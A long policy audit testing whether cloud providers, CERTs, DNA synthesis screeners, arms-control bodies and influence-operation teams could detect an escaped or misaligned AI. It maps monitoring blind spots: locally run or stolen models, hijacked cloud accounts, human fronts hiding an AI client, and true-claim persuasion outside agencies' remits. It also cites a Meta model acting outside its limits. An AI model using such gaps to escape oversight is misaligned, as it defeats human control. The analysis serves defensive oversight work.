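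CISA also published a new strategy in October 2026 that gives less priority to "threat-agnostic" work (protection that does not depend on what causes the harm) and more to finding adversaries inside networks and evicting them. The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), a summary of trade press coverage, says that the strategy gives little attention to AI. The change could matter for an AI intruder, because threat-agnostic defences work against any intruder, while a programme built around known adversaries works best against those already identified. The effect is hard to judge until CISA decides which services to reduce.

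The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, according to its 2025 annual review. It classed 204 of them as nationally significant, up from 89 a year earlier. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so its analysts can compare a victim's report with secret material. It is probably better placed than most CERTs to investigate who or what was behind an intrusion, though outsiders cannot see whether it considers AI systems as a possible source.

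ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the national teams that handle intrusions and helps them exchange information. It had somewhat more than a hundred staff in 2025. It also manages a reserve of private incident responders, for which the European Commission gave it €36 million over three years. An AI that broke into companies in several EU countries would first appear as separate national cases, and somebody would have to connect them through the network that ENISA supports.

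### Gold Eagle: a clearinghouse for flaws

The newest US institution on this route is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code that attackers can use to break into systems. AI models have begun to find such flaws faster than people can check and fix them. President Trump ordered the clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the White House launched it on 14 July.

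The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from CISA and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that, at the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Participation is voluntary. The White House did not name the companies involved, though SC Media expected Anthropic to be among them.

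Gold Eagle takes in reports of software flaws, mainly those found with AI. Its software helps check whether each flaw is real and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements then open a case in VINCE, an existing platform for coordinating the disclosure of flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. CERT/CC has run VINCE since 2020, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CERT/CC analysts work with the software's maker on a fix. Gold Eagle is meant to give software makers, infrastructure operators and government agencies a set of checked and ranked flaws, with patches where they exist.

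The published descriptions of Gold Eagle, the US vulnerability clearinghouse, mention no channel for reporting what an AI agent has done. The law firm Wiley explains in an alert on Mondaq that companies should keep reporting active incidents through existing channels. If an agent broke into a hospital through an unknown flaw, Gold Eagle could take a report of the flaw, but the hospital would report the break-in elsewhere, along with the agent's part in it. Gold Eagle's records might still help indirectly. If somebody had exploited a string of unrelated flaws before anyone reported them, an analyst might suspect one very capable attacker. No public description proposes using the records this way.

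Many specialists doubt that Gold Eagle will do much, even for flaws. Several spoke to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said that the government had no need to step in and should rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given this role. Katie Moussouris, an expert on flaw disclosure, said that CERT/CC lacked the money for enough analysts and that the Treasury lacked the relationships the work depends on. Dan Lorenc, who runs a software security company, expected most researchers to keep reporting flaws to the software's makers first. He and Moussouris saw some value in the project, particularly if it helps people decide which flaws to fix first.

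Moussouris also worried that putting so many unpatched flaws in one database would attract hackers. An AI system trying to gain access to many computers would have the same reason to break in. So although Gold Eagle offers some protection against the cyber-led route, it also needs to be secured against such an attack.

Gold Eagle's condition in late 2026 is unclear. CISA was due to move its flaw reports to VINCE-NT, a new platform that CERT/CC announced for 17 September, and to require it for all such reports after 17 November. Trump has since dismissed Sean Cairncross, the official who presented Gold Eagle to the press, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. A liability law that the White House considered essential to the project was due to expire on 30 September. No public figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has processed were found as of late November 2026, so there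 is no good way yet to tell whether the sceptics were right.

### What cloud companies can see

Rented computers are the obvious place for an escaped AI system to run, so cloud companies hold some of the best evidence of unexplained accounts and computing power. They already search most of this evidence, but for other purposes.

| Record | What it could show about an AI acting for itself | What companies usually search it for |
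|---|---|---|
| Billing | Spending that fits no known business | Payment fraud, stolen logins |
| Identity | One person fronting for many accounts | Fraud, customers under sanctions |
| Network flows: which machines connect, when, and how much data they send | A program copying itself to new machines; very large uploads | Spam, attacks, hijacked machines |
| Processor use | A large model running day and night | Hidden cryptocurrency mining |
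| Calls to hosted models | An agent's requests and the model's answers | Harmful content, breaches of the terms of use |

Some of these searches could catch an AI by accident. Cryptocurrency miners who use stolen accounts tend to start many powerful machines at once and run them at full capacity, and a large model copying itself to new machines might do much the same. An analyst who found it would close the account but would probably record the case as mining or fraud, because the evidence would fit either explanation and the customer's losses would have stopped.

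Cloud companies also promise business customers considerable privacy, even when they host the model. Microsoft, for example, has stored requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse of the OpenAI models it hosts, but has let approved customers opt out.

Identity checks could make anonymous accounts harder to get, but few governments require them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models. The department had not finalized the rule by mid-2025, and an auditor should check whether it has acted since. The EU's main cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires cloud companies to manage their risks and report serious incidents, but does not generally require them to verify customers' identities. China requires real-name registration for many online services. Companies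 elsewhere often check identity anyway, mostly to avoid fraud.

Even a strict rule would stop only some attempts. It would hinder an agent that invented a customer, but the freelancer who lent an agent his bank account could also use his genuine passport to open a cloud account for it. The Commerce Department's proposed rule would not cover him, because he is a domestic customer.

### Are calls to hosted models the best place to look?

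Most AI agents have two parts. A fairly small program runs on one machine and carries out actions, and a large model, often on another company's machines, chooses those actions. Whenever the agent needs a decision, the program sends the model a request and waits for the answer.

Bollinger and colleagues argue that these requests are the most reliable place to detect an AI outside human control. A few cloud companies host the most capable models. Letting models reason for longer when they answer also improves results, so a capable agent depends heavily on those companies' machines. An escaped agent could change its name, server and email address, but it would still have to call a model to reason. The practitioners Bollinger's team interviewed had more confidence in this lead than in any other.

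The argument has merit, but millions of ordinary programs make such calls, so a call alone proves nothing. The owner of a network might notice one coming from a machine that has no reason to make it, such as a payroll server, but encryption would normally hide the contents. The company that hosts the model can read the request, unless the customer has opted out, but may not know what kind of machine sent it or who controls that machine. Good detection would often need both the network owner's and the host's information, and usually no single organisation has both.

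For the same reason, the paper seems to overstate what outsiders could do. It claims that open-source methods, such as searching public records of domain names and security certificates, are enough. Those records can show that a server exists, but generally not the content of its calls to a model. The paper's own table rates the feasibility of monitoring these calls as medium, and that of detecting unexpected connections or copies as low unless a regulator provides access to private records.

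Locally run models are a more serious problem, because an agent that runs a downloaded model makes no calls to a host and this search would miss it. As with any open-weight model, the only outside evidence may be a cloud company's records of payments and processor use. If the agent runs on private or hijacked machines, even those records may not exist.

An agent could also call a hosted model through another customer's account. Criminals already steal cloud logins to run language models at the owner's expense. The host would log the calls under that customer's name, so the best clue might be the customer noticing unexpected charges.

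Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders can see less of what agents do as agents move from the cloud to local machines. How much this matters depends on the gap between the best hosted models and those an agent could run itself. An agent that needed one of the best models for a difficult intrusion would have to call a hosted model. For simpler work, such as sending convincing fraudulent emails, a downloaded model is probably good enough already. Monitoring calls is therefore most useful against the most capable agents, which are also the most worrying, but it becomes less useful as downloadable models improve.

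The theft of model weights also matters because a stolen copy of a leading model, running on hijacked or privately owned processors, could operate without calls to an outside provider. Protecting the weights therefore helps keep the monitoring of those calls useful. The paper considers theft a less central concern than before, because a thief still needs a great deal of computing power to use a stolen model well, but this reasoning applies mainly to human thieves with small budgets.

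This kind of theft is relatively easy to search for. The weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so copying them out produces an unusual amount of traffic. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Such a limit works the same way whether a spy, an employee or the model itself is copying the weights.

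### How the cyber route scores

These are the results of the coverage test for the three cyber-led precursors, on public evidence up to November 2026.

| Question | An agent acts outside its authorised scope | Unexplained accounts or computing power | Theft or copying of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone hold the data? | Yes, the operator and the victim | Yes for rented machines, often no for private ones | Yes, the developer and its hosting company |
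| Does anyone search it for this sign? | Yes for intrusions, unevenly for agents with legitimate access | Only for fraud, mining and similar abuse | Yes, as data theft |
| Can the AI be the suspect? | Yes at some developers, no category found at CERTs | None found | Possibly, where developers monitor their own agents |
| May or must the searcher pass findings on? | May, and sometimes must | May, within privacy law and contracts | May, and sometimes must |
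| Does a recipient compare routes? | None found; CERTs compare cyber reports with one another | None found | None found |

The cyber route is probably the best covered of the three because defenders can look for its most important signs, such as a stolen password or a large upload, and stop the damage before they know who is responsible. But if a CERT wrongly blames a criminal gang, it will warn other organisations about that gang's usual methods, and nobody will ask the developer whether one of its models is missing or misbehaving.

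Monitoring is weakest for unexplained cloud accounts. Victims of break-ins want them stopped, and developers have a commercial interest in protecting their weights, but a cloud company has no reason to investigate an agent that rents a server, pays on time and attacks nobody. That agent could spend months preparing something more harmful.

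## Checking the weapons route: DNA synthesis screening and the arms-control bodies

If the agent were preparing a biological weapon, it would eventually need physical material, and a company that makes DNA or RNA to order would be among the likeliest to notice. A customer sends the company a genetic sequence as a text file, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Short pieces can arrive within 24 hours and gene-length ones in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), a report by EBRC, a US engineering biology consortium. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the US think tank IFP, argues that almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on such material. Synthesis screening, the checking of these orders and the customers who place them, therefore covers a step that many attempts would require.

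### What happens to an order

When a university biologist opens an account to order a viral gene, the synthesis company (usually called the provider) takes her name, organisation and contact details. It should confirm that these are genuine and check her name against government sanctions lists. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares 2024 guidance from the US government, the UK government, an industry group and the International Organization for Standardization. All four call for an identity check on every customer.

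Software then compares her sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds nothing worrying, the order goes into production. A match is a "sequence of concern", one that could help somebody build a dangerous biological agent. Some programs also rank matches by level of concern, placing a gene for a microbe's ordinary metabolism below a gene for a toxin. This method works best on threats that resemble known ones. Gammack warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article from inside the industry, that it becomes less reliable as AI helps people design sequences unlike anything in nature.

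If screening finds a match, the provider asks whether the customer is a legitimate scientist with a legitimate use for that sequence. The customer might send publications, a government permit or a signature from their university's biosafety officer. The provider's staff then have to judge whether the answers fit the order, which can be difficult. Providers told Carter and colleagues that customers often describe their plans only as "research purposes". At one workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess flagged sequences from several organisms and came away with new respect for the people who do this work.

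The provider then fills or refuses the order, and may report it to the authorities. Either way, it should keep a record. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a guidance page from the US health department's preparedness office, also asks customers to keep records when they pass a sequence of concern to somebody else. For anyone trying to piece together evidence, the report matters more than the refusal, because if a provider refuses an order without reporting it, nobody outside the company learns that the customer tried.

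### Who sets the practice, and what they receive

Three organisations come up often in discussions of screening, but as far as the public record shows, none of them collects records of the industry's orders.

Since 2009, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a group of synthesis companies, has published a common screening protocol that its members promise to follow. Gammack, whose own company screens its orders, calls this "largely an honor system", because the companies have agreed on good behaviour and asked one another to comply. There is no public sign that members send their orders to the IGSC.

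The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, began work in 2024. It offers free screening software that providers can run themselves, along with customer forms and advice on how to judge the answers. The providers keep the information about their customers. IBBIS collects information about the providers themselves, and maintains a world map of synthesis companies and the rules that apply to them.

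SecureDNA comes closest to receiving orders. The project started at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, and its software is free. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that it breaks each order into fragments and compares them with a database of fragments from potential weapons, keeping both encrypted. This protects customers' trade secrets and prevents anyone from extracting a list of dangerous sequences from the database. But the encryption also makes the system poorly suited to studying who is ordering what, because it can tell a provider that an order matches something dangerous without building up a readable record of orders from all its users.

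A standard-setter can improve each company's checks, but to find a pattern across companies, someone has to pool the orders they receive, or at least some facts about those orders.

### How many providers screen

Only 69 of more than 700 known nucleic acid synthesis providers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) took these figures from the IBBIS map in March 2026. The study combines the map with published policies and technical standards, but did not survey providers. IBBIS's mapping covers more than 60 countries and includes in-depth interviews across 15 African countries. Researchers there reported little or no screening by the companies they bought from. Staff of RAND, IBBIS and SecureDNA wrote the study, and some of these organisations promote screening.

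The figure of 69 probably undercounts the companies that screen, because it leaves out any that check every order without advertising it. It also counts companies rather than orders. IFP reports that a small number of providers dominate the supply of complex genes, and if most of those screen, the share of worrying orders that are checked could be far above one in ten. The study doesn't estimate that share. However, a public statement about screening doesn't show that the screening is any good, and the study largely leaves out academic facilities and benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory.

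IFP estimates that roughly 80 per cent of commercial providers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. It adds that screening deters best when outsiders cannot tell which companies do it, whereas an auditor would want a public list. A regulator could keep the list confidential and publish only the number of companies that screen, but most countries have no regulator with that job.

### What no single provider can see

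Even a careful provider sees only its own orders. It does not know that another company refused the same customer last week, or that purchases from several companies belong to one project. Zakaria and colleagues cite a recent exercise in which researchers posed as a customer and showed that screening by individual companies can miss a danger that is visible only when their orders are viewed together. Better software at each company would help only partly, because each would still lack the other companies' records.

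In *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*, Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues (2026) propose a network to pool such records in the United States. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The network would analyse sequences and customer details from many providers, under a "safe harbor" that legally protects companies that share data. An analyst could then see that a refused customer had tried another provider, or that accounts in different names shared an address. The results would also show which kinds of sequence deserve a flag, a decision providers now make with little evidence.

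Such a network would be particularly useful against an AI that used several identities. AI developers already look for linked accounts among their own customers, but synthesis companies have no shared way to do this.

Companies have reasons not to share data about their orders. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that providers generally promise in their contracts not to share customers' details or sequences with third parties, and some consider that promise critical to their business. A central store of sensitive orders would also attract thieves, as the US clearinghouse for software flaws might. Sharing only refused orders would reduce both problems, but the store would then leave out every order that no provider found suspicious.

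### The US rules

For most of its history, DNA synthesis screening in the United States was voluntary. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* reports that in 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not properly vetted the buyer. According to Epstein and colleagues, the government issued its first guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, but neither version was binding by itself.

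That changed on 29 April 2024, when the White House issued a screening framework and required federally funded life-science researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from providers that followed it. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, and ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* has since carried a notice that agencies will revise or replace the framework. The replacement was 15 months late, which left companies with a partly abandoned rule to follow in the meantime. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that companies had until 13 October to start catching sequences by what they do as well as by what they resemble, and that the promised guidance had still not appeared.

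The replacement came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, sets out its main terms. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

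For the coverage test, the most important change is in reporting. The 2024 framework already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. Under the new policy, operators of verified screening software will also send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report any concern they cannot resolve. The FBI should end up with flagged orders from many companies, which is the closest any government's policy has come to pooling orders. This pool will hold only flagged orders, so it would do less than the network Seltzer and colleagues propose.

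The policy's main weakness is that it binds only people who take federal research money and the suppliers who want their business, leaving out privately funded laboratories and companies. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes it will push suppliers to screen everyone anyway, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*. This seems plausible for a large supplier that serves both kinds of customer, since running two procedures is inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen them. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts NIST will get the money for all the work it must now do quickly.

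Congress could close the gap. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 on 29 January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* notes that it also provides for audits and adversarial tests. A House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which starts in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

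Mandatory DNA synthesis screening has unusually wide support. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter on 3 June calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind backed it too, ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports. Major US synthesis companies have also endorsed a law that would apply to the whole market, because firms that screen orders now compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks.

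### The EU, the UK and everyone else

In June 2026 neither the EU nor the UK had a binding rule on screening, according to Zakaria and colleagues. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would require companies to screen and to report suspicious transactions, and would require makers of benchtop machines to build screening into them. The UK has had detailed guidance on customers, sequences and benchtop machines since 2024, but companies don't have to follow it. If the EU proposal becomes law in this form, it would cover private customers whom the US policy leaves out, but neither the EU law nor the US policy would cover the whole market. China has about 34 per cent of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk, and many other countries have not begun to discuss screening.

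### Chemicals, nuclear material and a treaty without inspectors

Governments rely on older institutions to monitor chemical and nuclear weapons, and these institutions collect most of their data from states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Member states declare which plants produce or handle listed chemicals and how much of these chemicals the country imports and exports, and OPCW inspectors visit plants to check the declarations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives states' accounts of their nuclear material and verifies them with inspections, cameras and seals. It also keeps a database of thefts, losses and smuggling cases that states report voluntarily. The database holds more than 4,000 incidents since 1993.

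These checks have a great advantage here because they do not depend on assumptions about who is taking the material. If a nuclear plant's accounts fail to balance, the inspectors will want to know why, whether a criminal, a government or an AI is responsible. But the OPCW and the IAEA mostly monitor facilities and quantities of material. They rarely see individual customers, so they would be unlikely to notice that an ordinary-looking buyer was acting for somebody else.

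Export-control offices do see customers, because a company that wants to send a listed chemical, microbe or machine abroad must apply for a licence and state who will receive it and why. Licensing officials have decades of experience with front companies. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea through firms in several countries. Each firm held only part of the paperwork, and intelligence services had to piece the network together. A front company working for an AI might look much the same on paper. A good licensing officer could well find the front, but would then look for a government or a sanctioned businessman behind it.

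The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. A small support unit in Geneva collects yearly reports from states on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many states do not send one. In 2022, states set up a working group to discuss verification, among other subjects. Van der Kley (2026), in *Voluntary Weapons Control*, suggests that progress is slow because biological weapons have traditionally been of little use on the battlefield, so states have limited interest in regulating the technologies behind them. That reasoning applies better to armies than to a misaligned AI, which might want a pathogen as a threat and have no territory or troops to protect from it. A private DNA order would not appear in a state's yearly report, so synthesis companies do much of the monitoring that inspectors do for other weapons.

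### Would anyone notice that the client was an AI?

The sequence check works regardless of who placed the order, so a gene for a dangerous toxin should set off the same alarm whether a terrorist, a careless student or an AI program requested it. This is the best protection on the weapons-led route, and it doesn't require screeners to add AI as a new category of suspect.

How well the customer check works depends on who places the order. The check is meant to establish that the person named on the order exists, has suitable training and has a reason to want the product. None of the practices that Carter and colleagues compare includes asking whether that person is acting on an AI's instructions. An AI that invented a scientist would still have difficulty ordering a sequence of concern, because a thorough provider would want evidence of an institution and a research history. If a real person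 or company places the order for an AI, the documents are genuine and the check may find nothing wrong.

The guidance covers intermediaries through supply chain screening. It distinguishes the customer, who places the order, from the end user, who works with the product. Under the guidance, resellers should identify the end user. Carter and colleagues consider supply chain screening the least developed of the five practices they studied. The practice relies on resellers to disclose that they are resellers, which a shell company set up to hide its client would not do.

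The definitions of "customer" and "end user" would also fit an AI client poorly, because neither describes a party that decides what to order but never handles it. The end user might be an honest technician at a contract laboratory, and the customer might be an honest company that hired the laboratory. Contract laboratories may have the best chance of noticing an AI client because, as Carter and colleagues point out, specialist firms learn a lot about their clients while negotiating a contract. The 2024 US framework gave screening duties to these firms and to "cloud laboratories", which run experiments on request.

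Research institutions are starting to use AI agents in their work, and an agent with access to a purchasing account could order something that nobody there had asked for. Every customer detail would be correct, so the provider could hardly detect this alone, but the institution could if it required a named person to confirm each sensitive order. On its form for sequences of concern, IBBIS asks for a signature from a biosafety officer or similar professional where the customer has one. Some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process, so IBBIS accepts other evidence that the institution is genuine, but this would not show whether a person there had approved the order.

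Providers may soon also use AI for some of the checking. Carter and colleagues cite an evaluation by Acelas and others (2026), in which advanced models with access to publication and sanctions databases matched the accuracy of human experts at about a tenth of the cost. This could make thorough checks affordable for small companies. But the model reviewing an order could be a copy of the model that placed it, so a provider worried about misaligned AI would want a person to review the most sensitive cases.

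### How the weapons route scores

The first column carries over the developers' results, and all the entries use public evidence up to November 2026.

| Question | A model gives weapons-relevant help | A suspicious DNA or RNA order | An intermediary buys for a hidden client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone hold the data? | Yes for hosted models, no for models on private hardware | Yes, the provider | Yes, but in pieces: suppliers, laboratories, banks, licensing offices |
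| Does anyone search it for this sign? | Yes, mostly through filters | Yes at providers that screen; outsiders can identify 69 of more than 700 | Partly, through export licensing and checks on resellers |
| Can the AI be the suspect? | None found | Not in the customer guidance, though the sequence check works without a suspect | None found |
| May or must the searcher pass findings on? | May, and sometimes must | May; certified US suppliers must as the new policy takes effect | May, and sometimes must |
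| Does a recipient compare routes? | None found | None found | None found |

The hidden client is the weakest of the three. Unlike a dangerous sequence, ordinary laboratory equipment is suspicious only because of who wants it and why, and the companies that sell it have few ways to find out.

The FBI is the obvious candidate to change the last row of the table. It investigates both computer intrusions and weapons, and within a year it should be receiving flagged DNA orders from every certified screening service. No public information shows whether an FBI analyst reviewing a flagged order could find out that a colleague was investigating a suspicious cloud account under the same name.

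## Checking the persuasion route: does anyone watch for an AI that wins people over?

The FBI also had a team for the persuasion route, the Foreign Influence Task Force, which investigated covert campaigns by other governments and passed leads to social media companies. The Justice Department closed it in February 2025, and two other federal bodies that did similar work closed or shrank later that year. Companies now do most of the visible work in the United States, while several European governments still run their own offices.

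Public posts and private conversations need separate checks because different organisations hold the data. Anybody can read a public post, and the platform also has a record of which device it came from. Private conversations with a chatbot are usually visible only to the user and the company that runs it.

### How a platform finds a fake network

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, looks for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for groups of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. According to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026), Meta removes these networks because of the deception, regardless of what they post or where they come from.

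An investigation typically starts from a lead, such as an automated alert or a tip from another company. Investigators then look for links that outsiders cannot see, such as accounts that share a device or network address, one bank card that pays for all their advertisements, or logins that follow a single office's working day. They work outwards from the accounts they are sure about, try to establish who is in charge, and remove the whole network at once. Afterwards, staff and software look for the same operators trying to return.

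One network in the August report came from Israel and, in Meta's view, probably worked for several paying clients. It had 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and four pages. The main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious groups and activists in countries such as France, Togo and Iran. Clusters of automated accounts used an AI service to write relevant comments under the main accounts' posts, which made those accounts look popular. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

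Every influence network in the report used generative AI in some way, and Meta still found them all through their behaviour, technical traces and links to one another. This is fairly good news for the audit because the method does not depend on spotting machine-written prose, and a network that an AI ran for itself would probably leave some of the same traces. But the report covers only networks that Meta caught, so it cannot show how many went unnoticed.

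Working out who is in charge would be harder. Meta traced another network, based in France and Spain, to freelancers who were probably working for people in Russia. As in the "Dark Clark" case, hired staff like these could hide an AI client as easily as a Russian one. An AI with some money could also buy accounts instead of creating them. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for use later, when their age would make them look more genuine.

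Meta says the AI section of its report covers hostile people's use of AI and leaves out incidents that an AI causes by itself. It still mentions one such incident, in which an unreleased Meta model interacted with a real website during a badly configured security test. So Meta knows its models can act outside their limits, but it handles this separately from influence operations, much as OpenAI does. Meta also says it has not yet seen hostile groups use AI agents extensively.

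The definition would not cover an AI that is open about being an AI, because it has no false identity. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed within hours, largely because the replies were public and clumsy. They would have been less likely to notice a subtler message in private conversations, because each user would have seen only their own.

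### What the platforms still publish

Meta used to report on these threats every quarter. Meta (2026) lists a report for the first quarter of 2025, then one covering the next two quarters together. The company has since moved to semiannual reporting, so an outsider may now wait half a year to learn about a campaign. The reports are still detailed. The August report gives the size of each network and often names the organisation behind it, and Meta shares technical traces with other researchers.

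Other companies vary in how much they disclose. In 2025 Google still published a quarterly bulletin on the influence campaigns it had removed, mostly from YouTube, and TikTok published its own list. Twitter, now X, once released large archives of posts from state-linked accounts, but stopped after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Outside researchers have also lost tools. X ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which many journalists and academics had used to follow posts as they spread.

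This matters because campaigns rarely stay on one platform. A network that Meta removed before Armenia's election in June 2026 also used TikTok and YouTube. Each company can examine the accounts on its own platform, but somebody else has to piece together the whole network.

### The US closures and the argument over free speech

Government offices used to do some of that joining. In September 2020, for example, Facebook removed a small network linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency after a tip from the FBI. The operators had set up a fake news site, given its invented editors AI-generated faces, and hired real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for.

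Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force on 5 February 2025. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed a State Department office that tracked foreign manipulation of information. That office had replaced the Global Engagement Center, whose legal authority Congress had let lapse the previous December. On 20 August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would cut her own office by more than 40 per cent (ODNI, 2025). The cuts included the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which monitored foreign efforts to influence the American public.

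Landay, a Reuters reporter, wrote that the restructuring eliminated the centre, while ODNI's *Fact Sheet* describes "refocusing" its functions. Officials called the centre redundant and said its core work would move elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, according to Marshall Independent's *Gabbard slashing intelligence office workforce and cutting budget by over $700 million* (2025). Outsiders have no good way to check how much of that work continued after the move.

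The administration's main argument was about free speech. In an executive order signed on his first day in office, President Trump accused the previous government of pressing platforms to suppress Americans' lawful speech. Rubio said much the same about the State Department's work, and Gabbard spoke of the "weaponization" of intelligence. One grievance was that the Global Engagement Center had paid $100,000 to a British group that also rated American news outlets for the risk of disinformation. Two conservative outlets sued. Defenders replied that the money had paid for work abroad. In 2024 the Supreme Court heard a broader case about government pressure on platforms but ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it never decided whether officials had gone too far.

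Critics of the closures worry that foreign interference now goes unnoticed. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* describes the centre as the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign states' interference in American elections and society, after earlier closures at four departments and agencies. The threat remains, and Meta has traced 53 of the networks it has removed over the years to Russia and 41 to Iran.

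An AI-run campaign would make this argument harder to settle. An analyst who finds a suspicious account may not know at first whether it belongs to a citizen, a foreign agent or a program, and may have to study a lot of lawful speech to find out. Anyone who wants a government office to look for AI persuaders has to answer the free-speech objection, perhaps by limiting the office to technical traces or requiring a warrant for anything private.

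None of these offices had a public programme aimed at misaligned AI, so the closures did not end one. The law that created the Foreign Malign Influence Center defines its subject as hostile efforts by, or on behalf of, a foreign government. It names Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and lets the director add other countries. At full strength, the centre might have found an AI-run campaign by chance, but the case would have fallen within its remit only if it suspected a foreign government was involved.

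### Europe's offices look for foreigners

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, has tracked Russian disinformation since 2015. It reports regularly on what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference, and its March 2025 report covered 505 incidents. France has VIGINUM, an agency under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat that has searched public posts for foreign interference since 2021. Sweden opened a Psychological Defence Agency in 2022, and the UK has a small team in its science and technology department.

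These offices also focus on foreign actors, though some define them more broadly than the American law does. The EEAS definition covers states, non-state actors and their proxies. The French decree on VIGINUM requires the involvement of a foreign state or a foreign non-state entity. The campaign must also spread plainly false or misleading claims on a large scale by artificial or automated means, and those claims must threaten the nation's fundamental interests.

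An AI that ran thousands of accounts would easily meet the condition about automation. The condition about foreign involvement is harder to apply, because a French company might have built the model, a French customer might be paying for it without knowing what it was doing, and the servers might be in Paris. The AI could also avoid false claims, since a campaign can persuade people with carefully selected true ones. VIGINUM's analysts might well notice such a campaign, but the decree would give them reason to drop it as a domestic matter.

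### What researchers can ask for under EU law

Independent researchers can investigate without a foreign suspect. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives them access to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025 they have also been able to apply for non-public data, which could include signs that one operator controls many accounts.

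Researchers apply for non-public data to a national regulator, most often Ireland's, because many large platforms have their European headquarters there. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and explain which data they need, why, and how they will protect it. The regulator has about four months to decide. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it lacks the data or that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

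The research must concern a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections or public debate. The act requires platforms to consider how "automated exploitation" of their services affects these risks, and it does not limit this to automation by particular actors. A university could therefore apply to study accounts that AI systems run, whoever owns them. On paper, this gives researchers a better chance to study such accounts than any other rule on public posts.

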